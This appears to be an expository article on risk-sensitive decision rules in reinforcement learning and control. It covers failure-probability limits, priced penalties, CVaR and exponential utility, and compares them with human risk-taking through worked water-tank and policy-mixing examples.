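# Risk-sensitive decision rules in reinforcement learning and control, and how far they resemble human risk-taking

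## What risk means when choices follow one another

A risk-sensitive decision rule chooses actions by considering more than the average result. Such rules are used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and in control engineering, where a designer uses a model of a machine or plant to work out how to control it. The usual aim in both fields is the best average result, which is a poor aim when a rare failure can wreck the plant or kill somebody. Some risk-sensitive rules therefore limit the probability of failure or penalise it, while others give bad outcomes extra weight. Psychologists and neuroscientists have borrowed these rules to describe how people and animals behave under threat, though how far the resemblance goes is an open question.

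### A water tank as a decision problem

Suppose an apartment building has a rainwater tank on its roof. Once an hour, a controller reads the water level and sets a valve that feeds the taps below. Releasing too much water leaves the building short, so it has to buy water from the mains. If the controller releases too little, the tank overflows in a heavy shower and water comes through the ceiling.

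This is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. The state is the water level, the action is the valve setting, and the reward is a negative number, the penalty for that hour. The model assumes that how the tank reached its present level makes no difference to what comes next. This assumption can fail because showers come in spells, so the last hour's rain helps to predict the next hour's. A careful designer therefore includes recent rainfall in the state.

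A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, for instance "valve fully open above 80%, otherwise half open". Running a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and their sum is the return:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 10 now and another 10 an hour later add up to 19. Because the rain is random, the same policy gives a different return on each run. The expected value is the average return, weighted by the probability of each run: $V^\pi(x) = \mathbf{E}[R \mid x_0 = x]$ for policy $\pi$ and starting state $x$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this aim risk-neutral, because it leaves out the variance and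 everything else about the shape of the distribution of returns.

### Equal averages, unequal danger

Suppose a steady policy keeps the tank fairly low and costs the owner 10 every day. A brimming policy keeps it nearly full and costs 5 on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day the tank overflows and the bill is 505. The brimming policy's average daily cost is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 505 = 10, the same as the steady policy's, so a controller that minimises expected cost ranks them equally.

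The difference grows with time. Over 100 independent days both policies cost 1,000 on average, but the brimming policy has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, of flooding the building at least once. The danger also depends on what the controller will do later. A nearly full tank is harmless if the policy opens the valve at the first sign of rain, but dangerous if it waits. So a state, unlike a lottery ticket, has a risk only under a given policy.

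Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, reject both planning for the average outcome and planning for the worst case. A passenger would not happily ride in a car that only avoids crashing on average, but a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Similarly, *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes a rescue robot that plans for the worst case and may find no feasible path through the rubble. Still, the worst case matters because policies with similar averages can have very different worst cases. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44 + 2\gamma$, while another yields $310 + 2\gamma$ on both measures. Maximising the average gains one unit in the mean but gives up 266 units in the worst case. Most of the interesting rules lie between these extremes,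 and they differ in how they define risk.

### Three meanings of risk

Researchers have used "risk" to mean the spread of the return, the badness of its worst part, or the probability of entering an error state, which is a state that counts as failure, such as an overflowing tank. Three more invented policies for the rooftop tank show how these meanings differ. An even-odds policy costs 5 or 15 with equal probability. A windfall policy costs 11 on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day the owner sells surplus water and ends up 89 ahead. An unbilled policy costs 10 every day and spills water onto a public footpath on one day in 20, but the owner is never billed for the spills.

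| Policy | Mean daily cost | Standard deviation | Average of the worst 5% | Chance of overflow per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brimming | 10 | 49.7 | 105 | 1% |
| Even odds | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Windfall | 10 | 9.9 | 11 | 0 |
| Unbilled | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5% |

The windfall policy is riskier than the even-odds policy when measured by spread but safer when measured by the worst 5% of days, because all of its extra spread comes from an unexpectedly good outcome. The unbilled policy appears exactly as safe as the steady policy on both measures, even though it overflows more often than any other policy in the table.

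The oldest and still the most common meaning of risk is the spread of the return. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) defines all risk-sensitive reinforcement learning by a penalty on the variability of the return. The exponential-utility criterion, which averages an exponential of the return, is also approximately the mean adjusted for variance when the sensitivity to risk is mild. García and Fernández object that variance penalises good surprises as much as bad ones and can understate rare, severe events. Engineers still have a practical reason to use variance. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), people who run manufacturing processes want a single risk parameter that they can interpret, and variance matches their notion of process variability.

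Tail measures of risk depend only on the worst outcomes in the distribution. The best known is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, which the table gives for α = 0.05. Using a tail measure instead of the mean can reverse a decision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a drone example in which a risky action has the better mean return but a safer one is better on a tail measure.

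Failure probability is a different kind of quantity, because it need not refer to the return at all. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, mark out a set $\Phi$ of error states and define the risk of a state $x$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$\rho^\pi(x) = \mathbf{P}(\exists i : x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x),$$

the chance that a run starting from $x$ ever enters $\Phi$. Their main example is also a tank, one that feeds a distillation column in a chemical plant. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, and the reward depends only on how far the outflow departs from that figure. A controller that holds the outflow at 0.8 whatever happens therefore earns the best possible return on every run, with zero variance, while nothing stops the level from leaving its permitted range. The best and the worst return are identical, so neither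 a variance penalty nor a worst-case rule can detect the problem.

This is arguably a result of how Geibel and Wysotzki defined the reward. If they had subtracted a penalty from the return for each violation, both kinds of measure would have reflected it. They kept violations out of the return partly for moral reasons. In a chemical plant, the return stands for the yield, and too much heat or pressure may make the plant explode. They consider it inappropriate for the return to also reflect the harm from an explosion when human lives are at stake. Their practical reason is that a designer who attaches a large penalty to error states still does not know how probable those states will be under the resulting policy. If the failure probability is a separate quantity, the designer can set a maximum for it, called a risk limit, or trade it against the return at a stated rate.

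Majumdar and Pavone start from the opposite assumption. Their first axiom expresses all costs, including crashes, in money, and they interpret risk as the deposit that an imaginary certification agency would demand from a robot's owner before allowing the robot to operate. They share the dislike of ad hoc penalties, which they call "cost function hacking", but propose a better measure on a single scale instead. They also identify a real weakness in rules that bound a probability. Such rules suit yes-or-no events like a collision, but they don't account for how severe the outcome is beyond the threshold. A limit on the probability of overflow, for example, treats a wet ceiling and a collapsed one alike unless the designer defines separate error states for them. A single scale loses little when the harm comes in degrees and has a market price. The case for keeping failure separate from other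 costs is strongest when the failure is final and any price for it would be arbitrary.

### Two theories of how people take risks

Economists and psychologists first studied risk in single gambles rather than sequences, and their theories value all outcomes on one scale. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. If the utility curve flattens as wealth grows, a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, and the chooser is risk-averse. An owner with 1,000 in the bank and logarithmic utility would find one day of the brimming policy as bad as a certain bill of 11.92, and so would choose the steady policy, which costs 10.

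Kahneman and Tversky (1979) used a series of choice problems in *Prospect theory* to argue that expected utility does not describe how people choose. For example, people give too little weight to merely probable outcomes when comparing them with certain ones. In the theory they proposed instead, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final wealth. The value curve is steeper for losses than for gains (loss aversion), and it usually flattens with distance from the reference point in both directions. Decision weights replace probabilities and are generally lower, except that small probabilities get too much weight, which Kahneman and Tversky suggest may help to explain the appeal of both insurance and gambling. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) extended the theory to gambles with any number of outcomes and allowed separate weighting functions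 for gains and losses.

The brimming policy serves as a worked gamble. Assume an owner who is used to paying 10 a day, so that 10 is the reference point and the steady policy has a value of zero. The brimming policy then offers a gain of 5 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 495 with probability 0.01. For illustration, let the value of a gain be its square root and the value of a loss be minus twice its square root:

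- The gain is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the loss −2√495 ≈ −44.5.
- With the true probabilities the total is 0.99 × 2.24 − 0.01 × 44.5 ≈ +1.77, so the owner would take the gamble.
- With decision weights of 0.91 for the gain and 0.05 for the loss, the total is about −0.19, and the owner refuses.

If losses were not doubled, the total would be positive even with the distorted weights, so the refusal here requires both loss aversion and probability weighting. Even slightly lowering the weight on the overflow, from 0.05 to 0.045, would make the owner accept. A theory with several adjustable numbers can fit either choice, which matters for any claim that it, or a rival, describes what people do.

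The machine rules resemble some of these theories. Majumdar and Pavone compare a reshaped cost function to a utility curve, and they consider prospect theory closely related to the risk measures they recommend for robots. But the similarity is between equations, and people might make choices quite differently.

### What "resembles" can mean

The claim that a decision rule resembles human behaviour needs different evidence depending on whether it means that people make the same choices as the rule, that they reach those choices by the same computation, or that their brains carry signals corresponding to the quantities in the rule.

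Watching what people pick is enough to show whether their choices match a rule's, but a match is weak evidence that they compute those choices in the same way. A variance penalty, CVaR, logarithmic utility and a daily overflow limit of 0.5% would all reject the brimming policy, so a person who turns it down could be following any of them. Evidence for a shared computation has to come from problems on which the candidate rules recommend different choices. A person who dislikes spread should choose the even-odds policy over the windfall policy, while a person who fears the worst days should do the reverse. Only someone for whom overflow matters in itself has a reason to pay extra for the steady policy over the unbilled one. Researchers then have to compare how well the rival rules fit the whole pattern of choices.

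The distinction matters in practice for psychiatry. In *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review of work on machines, people and animals, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) ask whether a patient who avoids too much is optimising a pathological objective or applying a maladaptive shortcut to a normal one. The avoidance might look the same in both cases. They also list as unsolved when a harm is better treated as an explicit constraint than as one term in a sum of rewards and costs, and how to test this.

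Evidence about brain signals requires recordings made while people choose or learn, and a model that predicts the signal in advance. Mahajan and Seymour describe an experiment by Yael Niv and colleagues that covered all three levels. Participants learned the values of stimuli with equal means and different variances. Of three learning models, the one that best fit their choices gives different weights to positive and negative prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Brain-scan signals from the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, tracked these errors closely enough for the researchers to infer the learned values from them. However, risk in this experiment meant the variance of rewards, so the result cannot show whether people treat the chance of entering an error state as a separate quantity.

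## Theory: limiting the chance of failure or putting a price on it

### Failure probability as an expected sum

Geibel and Wysotzki express the probability of failure as an expected total cost, so the methods that handle expected return can handle it too. They define $\rho^\pi(x)$ as the probability that a run from state $x$ under policy $\pi$ ever enters an error state. A run ends when it enters an error state or reaches a harmless end, such as a goal. They add an extra state that the process moves to after either ending. Moving there from an error state costs 1, and every other step costs 0.

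A run that fails therefore has a total cost of exactly 1, and a run that does not fail has a total of 0. If 3 runs in 100 fail, the average total is 0.03, which is also the failure probability. Writing $\bar r_i$ for the cost at step $i$,

$$\rho^\pi(x) = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \bar r_i \;\middle|\; x_0 = x\right].$$

A program that can estimate expected returns can estimate failure probabilities in the same way. Until a run ends, the current state's failure probability is the average of the possible next states' failure probabilities, weighted by how likely each next state is.

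The formula has no discount factor, and adding one would change its meaning, because late failures would count for less than early ones. If a tank has a 1% chance of overflowing each day, the chance that it eventually overflows is 1, but with a discount factor of 0.9 per day the expected sum is about 0.08. A limit on failure probability also requires a finite run, because any constant daily chance of failure, however small, makes failure nearly certain if the run is long enough. The designer therefore has to say whether the limit covers a day, a season or the life of the building.

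### A limit and a price

Geibel and Wysotzki use failure probability in two different problems. In the constrained problem, the designer sets a risk limit $\omega$ and looks for the best policy that respects it:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^\pi(x) \le \omega \ \text{ for every starting state } x \text{ of interest}.$$

If there are several starting states, $V^\pi$ here is the average value over them. The problem may have no solution. For example, if even the safest policy fails 3% of the time, no policy can meet a limit of 2%.

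The weighted problem has no limit. It combines the two quantities into one score:

$$\max_\pi \; \xi V^\pi - \rho^\pi, \qquad \xi \ge 0.$$

At $\xi = 0$ the score depends only on the probability of failure, and as $\xi$ grows the return comes to dominate. Dividing the score by $\xi$ gives $V^\pi - \rho^\pi/\xi$, so $1/\xi$, the risk-cost weight, is the amount of return subtracted for a policy that is certain to fail. At $\xi = 0.02$ the weight is 50, and each extra percentage point of failure probability lowers the rescaled score by 0.5.

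Control engineers call the risk limit a chance constraint, which requires stated conditions to hold with probability at least $p$. Geibel and Wysotzki took their chemical-plant tank from earlier work of this kind. The tank level and the concentrations of two substances all had to stay within range throughout the run with probability at least $p$, which is a risk limit with $\omega = 1 - p$. Applying the same probability to each step separately would allow more risk over the whole run. For example, if each of 24 hours must be safe with probability 0.99, the chance of at least one failure during the day can reach 21% when the hours are independent, and 24% at worst.

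The constrained problem is related to the constrained Markov decision process, whose standard theory comes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) describes the general form, in which the designer maximises the expected total of one reward function while requiring the expected totals of others to reach set levels. A ceiling on expected cumulative cost is the same kind of constraint with the sign reversed. Failure probability fits this form only because Geibel and Wysotzki constructed a cost that a run can incur at most once.

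An ordinary cumulative cost can count several failures in the same run. Suppose a tank overflows five times in 1% of runs under one policy, and once in 5% of runs under another. Both policies average 0.05 overflows per run, so a cap on the expected number of overflows treats them alike. But their failure probabilities are 1% and 5%, so a 2% limit on failure probability would allow only the first policy. Which measure is better depends on whether the first overflow in a run does most of the damage.

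There are two smaller differences. The constraints Szepesvári describes apply to an average over starting states, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki apply their limit to each starting state separately. Under an average, a policy could be very dangerous from one starting state if it were safe enough from the rest. Szepesvári also uses a single discount factor for all the totals, while a risk limit usually combines a discounted return with an undiscounted chance of failure. The weighted problem differs even more from Altman's because it sets no limits, so the weighted rule will accept any probability of failure if the return is high enough.

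### Why a price on failure reduces to ordinary expected reward

The weighted rule looks like a new way of making decisions, because it keeps track of failure separately from return. However, if both quantities have the same discount factor $\gamma$, the score collapses into a single expected sum:

$$\xi V^\pi - \rho^\pi_\gamma = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (\xi r_t - \bar r_t)\right] = \xi\, \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t - \tfrac{1}{\xi}\bar r_t\right)\right].$$

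Here $\rho^\pi_\gamma$ is the discounted probability of failure, which equals the actual probability when $\gamma = 1$. Multiplying every policy's score by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. So, as Geibel and Wysotzki point out, the weighted rule has the same best policies as ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state.

If the return is discounted and the failure probability is not, a fixed penalty no longer works, because the penalty would have to grow with time to cancel the discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure at step 10 would need a penalty nearly three times as large as one at the start. The weighted rule is still a case of expected utility, because it gives each complete run a number, $\xi R - 1$ if the run fails and $\xi R$ if it does not, and maximises the average of these numbers.

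Even if a participant's choices fit the weighted rule perfectly, they therefore cannot show whether the participant is using that rule or maximising expected utility with a strong dislike of failing, because both lead to the same choice in every problem. Evidence that the brain tracks failure probability separately would have to come from another source, such as recordings of brain activity.

A risk limit is different, because there are problems in which it leads to choices that no penalty can produce.

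### Three policies and a coin

Suppose a designer has three policies to choose from and a risk limit of 0.10. The table gives each policy's value and failure probability, then its weighted score ($\xi$ times value, minus failure probability) at three settings of $\xi$.

| Policy | Value | Failure probability | Score at ξ = 0.005 | Score at ξ = 0.013 | Score at ξ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
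| A | 10 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.230 |
| B | 13 | 0.08 | −0.015 | 0.089 | 0.245 |
| C | 20 | 0.15 | −0.050 | 0.110 | 0.350 |

The risk limit rules out C, and B has a higher value than A, so the constrained problem selects B. The weighted rule never selects B, whatever the weight $\xi$ on value. B scores higher than A only when $3\xi > 0.06$, which means $\xi > 0.02$. But C scores higher than B whenever $7\xi > 0.07$, which means $\xi > 0.01$. Any weight large enough to put B above A therefore also puts C above B.

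This causes trouble for a designer who adjusts the weight to satisfy the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm starts at $\xi = 0$ and raises the weight until the failure probability exceeds the limit. Here it would start with A, switch directly to C at $\xi = 0.013$, and return to A because C's failure probability of 0.15 is over the limit. The designer would get a value of 10, although B also meets the limit and has a value of 13.

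A designer can do better than B by choosing randomly between A and C. Suppose a weighted coin picks C with probability $q$ and A otherwise at the start of each run. The overall failure probability is $0.02 + 0.13q$, which reaches 0.10 at $q = 8/13$. The value is then $10 + 10 \times 8/13$, or about 16.15. B lies below the straight line from A to C on a graph of value against failure probability, so a mix with the same failure probability as B would also have a higher value, about 14.6.

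Random choice is a general feature of constrained problems. Szepesvári illustrates it with two states, left and right, and two reward functions, a main one and a second whose average must not fall below zero. Only the first step counts. A run that begins on the right earns 1 on both rewards. On the left, staying put earns nothing, while moving right earns 1 on the main reward but loses 1 on the second. If three runs in four begin on the left, always moving breaks the constraint and never moving gives an average main reward of 0.25. Moving from the left with probability 1/3 satisfies the constraint exactly and doubles that average to 0.5. The best probability depends on how often runs begin on the left. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

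Little randomness is needed. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), on allocating patients to treatments, uses Altman's results to show that some optimal policy makes no more random choices than there are constraints. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) similarly proves that a mixture of $N+1$ fixed policies is enough for $N$ constraints in continuous time. One limit therefore requires at most two policies, as with A and C.

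The weight $\xi = 0.013$ sets the right trade-off between risk and return, but it does not single out this mixture. It treats a failure as equivalent to losing about 77 in value, which matches the effect of relaxing the limit: moving it from 0.10 to 0.11 would add about 0.77 to the best achievable value. However, A, C and every mixture of them have the same score at this weight, so a designer who simply maximises the score could end up with C alone, which breaks the limit. Szepesvári makes this point about constrained problems in general and compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt.

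His remedy is to let the weight on a constraint adapt during learning, rising while the policy violates the constraint and falling otherwise. He argues that the weight has to adjust faster than the policy. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy then settled at the right mixture, but it kept swinging between the two pure actions when he reversed the speeds. He says that most published methods of this type adjust the policy faster, and admits that he has not seen a complete analysis of his proposal.

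Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove more generally that no reward function that stays fixed over time can express some problems in a class that includes constrained ones. A fixed penalty for failure is part of such a reward function, so a better choice of penalty would not fix the trouble with B and the mixture.

Designers still have reasons to avoid choosing a policy at random. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies without randomness because these are more efficient and make the controller's behaviour predictable. Szepesvári observes that randomness raises questions of accountability in applications such as autonomous driving. An engineer can record the random numbers and reproduce a crash, but would still have to explain to a victim's family why the car used the dangerous policy that day. The limit on failure holds only on average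 over the random choice. In the example, 8 runs in 13 use C and have a failure probability of 0.15.

Giving up randomness also makes the mathematics harder. When a policy may randomise, its value depends linearly on how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The search for the best policy is then a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Without randomness, even checking whether any policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. Szepesvári proves this using a problem already known to be NP-hard, that of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. He turns it into a constrained decision problem in which only a policy that makes such a trip can meet the constraints.

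### Objections to a hard limit

The most general objection to hard limits is that they can violate the axioms of expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences amount to maximising expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness (the person can compare any two options), transitivity (a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), independence and continuity. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that hard limits in constrained Markov decision processes can violate the last two.

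Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Under a failure probability limit of 0.10, A is preferable to C because C exceeds the limit. Now suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the designer's chosen policy runs. If it does not run, the value and the failure probability are both zero. Choosing A now gives a value of 5 and a failure probability of 0.01, while choosing C gives 10 and 0.075. Both are within the limit, so C is now preferable. The limit therefore violates independence, because the preference reversed when both policies were mixed with the same option in the same proportions.

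Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The earlier mixture of A and C has a value of 16.15 and a failure probability of exactly 0.10, and the limit ranks it first, A second and C last. With no further chance of C, this mixture is better than A. Any further chance of C, however small, pushes it past the limit and makes it worse than A, so no mixture of it and C is exactly as good as A. Bowling and colleagues' own example for continuity seems to contain a slip, since they call an option infeasible although it satisfies the constraint in their table. The argument works once that option is replaced by one that breaks the constraint.

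How much these violations matter depends on the purpose of the rule. For a theory of human choice they are hardly a defect, because Kahneman and Tversky had already shown that people depart from expected utility, and Bowling and colleagues note that early critics found independence implausible. The violations also provide a useful test, because the weighted rule can never produce them. A person who prefers A to C on their own, but C to A when a coin toss might cancel the run, is not maximising expected utility with a fixed penalty for failure. Such a reversal would rule out a simple price on failure, but it would not prove that the person has a risk limit, because other theories also allow it.

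For a designer, the more practical worry is how a limit treats risks on either side of it. Below the limit, any gain in return justifies any increase in risk. Suppose a fourth policy has a value of 10.01 and a failure probability of 0.10. The constrained rule ranks it above A, although over 1,000 runs this choice would gain only 10 units of return and cause 80 additional failures. Above the limit, no gain is large enough, so the rule rejects even a policy with a value of 1,000 and a failure probability of 0.101. In effect, the penalty for failure is zero up to 10% and infinite beyond it, and few people would defend either. A designer can fix the problem below the limit by penalizing failure there too, but must then choose the penalty that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

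### When free information does harm

The value of information is how much knowing it improves the expected result. Free information can never have a negative value for a person who maximises expected utility, because they could ignore it. But Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance constraint in which information from a sample had a negative value and perfect information had an even lower one.

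As a simpler example, suppose an operator must choose between a safe act worth 6 and a risky act worth 10. The risky act fails only in storms, which occur with probability 0.1, and in a storm it fails with probability 0.4. Its overall failure probability is therefore $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. This is below a risk limit of 0.05, so the operator may take the risky act and gets a value of 10.

Now suppose the operator gets a free, perfectly accurate weather forecast and reapplies the limit after reading it. On calm days the risky act cannot fail, so nothing changes. When a storm is forecast, the risky act has a failure probability of 0.4, eight times the limit, so the operator must take the safe act. The average value falls to $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 9.6$. An operator who cared only about value within the rules would give up as much as 0.4 in value to avoid seeing the forecast.

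The forecast does harm here only if value is the sole measure of success, because it also eliminates every failure. The operator gives up 0.4 in value to remove 0.04 of failure probability, or 10 units of value per failure avoided. If a failure does more than 10 units of damage, everyone affected is better off with the forecast. An operator who followed the weighted rule would take this into account automatically. In a storm, the risky act scores 10 minus 0.4 times the price of failure, so the safe act scores higher when the price is above 10. When the price is lower, the operator ignores the forecast. Either way, the forecast cannot lower the operator's expected score.

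Blau's example started an argument that lasted more than a decade. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, complaining that Blau had only sketched his wider philosophical objections. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of corrective action once the uncertain events are known. They found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

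Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, seemed to resolve Blau's dilemma by using a utility function to calculate the value of sample information. LaValle (1987) objected that the utility function produced a problem that was not equivalent to the original, so the result did not answer Blau. This objection seems right, because the utility function restores the guarantee about information by replacing the limit on the chance of failure with a price on failure. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within the chance-constrained framework.

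The problem has practical consequences when a regulator sets the limit. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, consider a manager who must repair a structure whenever its probability of failure exceeds a threshold. If repairs cost the manager more than the risk does, the manager may prefer not to inspect the structure, and may even pay to avoid an inspection. This happens when rules depend on what the manager believes about the structure's condition, since an inspection changes those beliefs. A rule that forbids an action in a certain physical condition doesn't have this effect, because it is equivalent to assigning that action an infinite cost in that condition.

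In one example, a system is either sound or damaged. A manager who does nothing loses 0 if it is sound and 6 if it is damaged. A moderate intervention loses 1 if the system is sound and 4 if it is damaged, and a third option loses 4 or 2, respectively. The regulation requires the moderate intervention whenever the probability of damage is between 15% and 85%. Just below 15%, the manager does nothing and expects to lose about 0.9. Just above it, the required intervention raises the expected loss to about 1.45, so a manager near this threshold has reason to avoid learning more about the system's condition. Just below 85%, the manager instead has reason to seek even weak evidence of damage, because crossing the threshold permits the third option and cuts the expected loss from about 3.55 to 2.3. The same regulation can therefore make people avoid useful inspections and overpay for nearly worthless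 ones.

Defenders of risk limits can reply that the harm comes from applying the limit again after the news. The operator in the storm example could instead choose a complete plan before seeing the forecast, and apply the limit once, to the plan as a whole. There are four plans:

| Plan | Value | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Risky act whatever the forecast | 10 | 0.04 |
| Risky act if calm, safe act if stormy | 9.6 | 0 |
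| Safe act if calm, risky act if stormy | 6.4 | 0.04 |
| Safe act whatever the forecast | 6 | 0 |

All four satisfy the limit of 0.05, and the best of them is worth 10, the same as without a forecast. The forecast cannot lower this value, because the plans that ignore it are still available. Pozzi and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that information never hurts a decision maker who faces no such regulations. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for cautious decision makers who do not know the exact probabilities and judge each policy by its worst case. Free information can harm them only if they are forced to act on it.

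A limit on the whole plan can even make the forecast valuable. If the limit were 0.03, an operator with neither a forecast nor a coin to flip would have to take the safe act every time and would get a value of 6. With the forecast, the operator could take the risky act only on calm days and get 9.6.

The reply requires the operator to carry out the plan. Under the limit of 0.05, this means going ahead with the risky act even after a storm is forecast, when the chance of failure is 40%. Many operators would change their minds at that point, so the plan lacks what theorists call time consistency. The mixture of A and C has the same weakness. Anyone who checks the limit again after the coin has landed on C will find a failure probability of 0.15 and stop the run, which removes the mixture's extra value. Applying the limit only once makes sense for an operator who faces the same gamble many times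 and answers for the overall failure rate, but it is much harder to justify to the people who are in the building during the storm.

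## Theory: giving bad outcomes extra weight

A risk limit and a penalty for failure both require the designer to specify which states count as failure. Other rules use the probability distribution of the return instead, and give low returns more weight than an ordinary average would. These rules differ in which outcomes get extra weight and how much.

### One tree and two plans

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, use a small decision tree that separates several of these rules. The chooser starts in state A. Going left means a certain loss of 4. Going right pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. There the chooser can settle for 0, or gamble and get 1 with probability 0.9 or −2 with probability 0.1. Going left is plainly a mistake in this version of the tree, which leaves two plans:

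- The gambling plan goes right and gambles at B. It yields 2 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.09 and −2 with probability 0.01.
- The settling plan goes right and settles at B. It yields 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.

The table scores both plans under each rule. Higher scores are better, and the formulas follow below.

| Rule | Gambling plan | Settling plan |
|---|---|---|
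| Mean | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Worst case | −2 | 0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.753 | 1.620 |
| Exponential utility, β = 1 | 1.475 | 1.506 |
| Value-at-risk, α = 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Unequal error scaling, κ = 0.8 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

Knowing that a decision-maker is cautious is not enough to predict its choice. One that uses CVaR at α = 0.1 compares plans by the average of their worst 10% of outcomes, so it can prefer a plan whose single worst outcome is worse than the alternative's.

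### Worst case, variance and exponential utility

The most cautious rule scores a policy by the lowest return that has any chance of happening:

$$\rho_{\text{worst}}(R) = \min\{x : \mathbf{P}(R = x) > 0\}.$$

Matthias Heger showed in 1994 how a program could learn with this rule. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the program's estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When a step leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the program sets

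$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

The estimates start high and can only fall, so one bad experience lowers an estimate permanently. Probabilities don't affect the estimates, so the gambling plan would score −2 even if the chance of losing 2 were one in a billion.

Subtracting a multiple of the variance, as in $\mathbf{E}[R] - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(R)$, takes every outcome into account. With λ = 0.5, the gambling plan scores 1.87 − 0.5 × 0.233 = 1.753. Only the gambling plan can lose anything, but its variance is lower than the settling plan's 0.36 because it usually ends at 1 when the settling plan would have ended at 0.

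Exponential utility puts more weight on rare losses. Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought it into Markov decision processes in 1972. In the form that Mortensen and Talebi (2026) use in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, the score is

$$\rho_\beta(R) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbf{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right].$$

This score is the certain payment that someone with utility $(1 - e^{-\beta x})/\beta$ would consider exactly as good as the gamble. The chooser is risk-averse when β is positive and risk-seeking when β is negative. As β approaches 0, the score approaches the gamble's mean payoff.

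The link with variance comes from splitting the return into its mean μ and a deviation $D$, which has mean 0 and variance σ². Then $\mathbf{E}[e^{-\beta R}] = e^{-\beta\mu}\,\mathbf{E}[e^{-\beta D}]$. For small β, $e^{-\beta D}$ is about $1 - \beta D + \beta^2 D^2/2$, and the average of this is $1 + \beta^2\sigma^2/2$. Since $\ln(1+x) \approx x$ for small $x$,

$$\rho_\beta(R) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\left(-\beta\mu + \frac{\beta^2\sigma^2}{2}\right) = \mu - \frac{\beta}{2}\sigma^2.$$

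The two sides are exactly equal when the return has a normal distribution. Otherwise the next term is $\beta^2\,\mathbf{E}[D^3]/6$, which is negative when the distribution has a long bad tail. At β = 0.1, the gambling plan scores 1.858 under the approximation and 1.857 under the exact rule. At β = 1, it scores 1.753 and 1.475, and the two rules choose different plans. The approximation is therefore reliable only when risk sensitivity is mild or the tails are thin.

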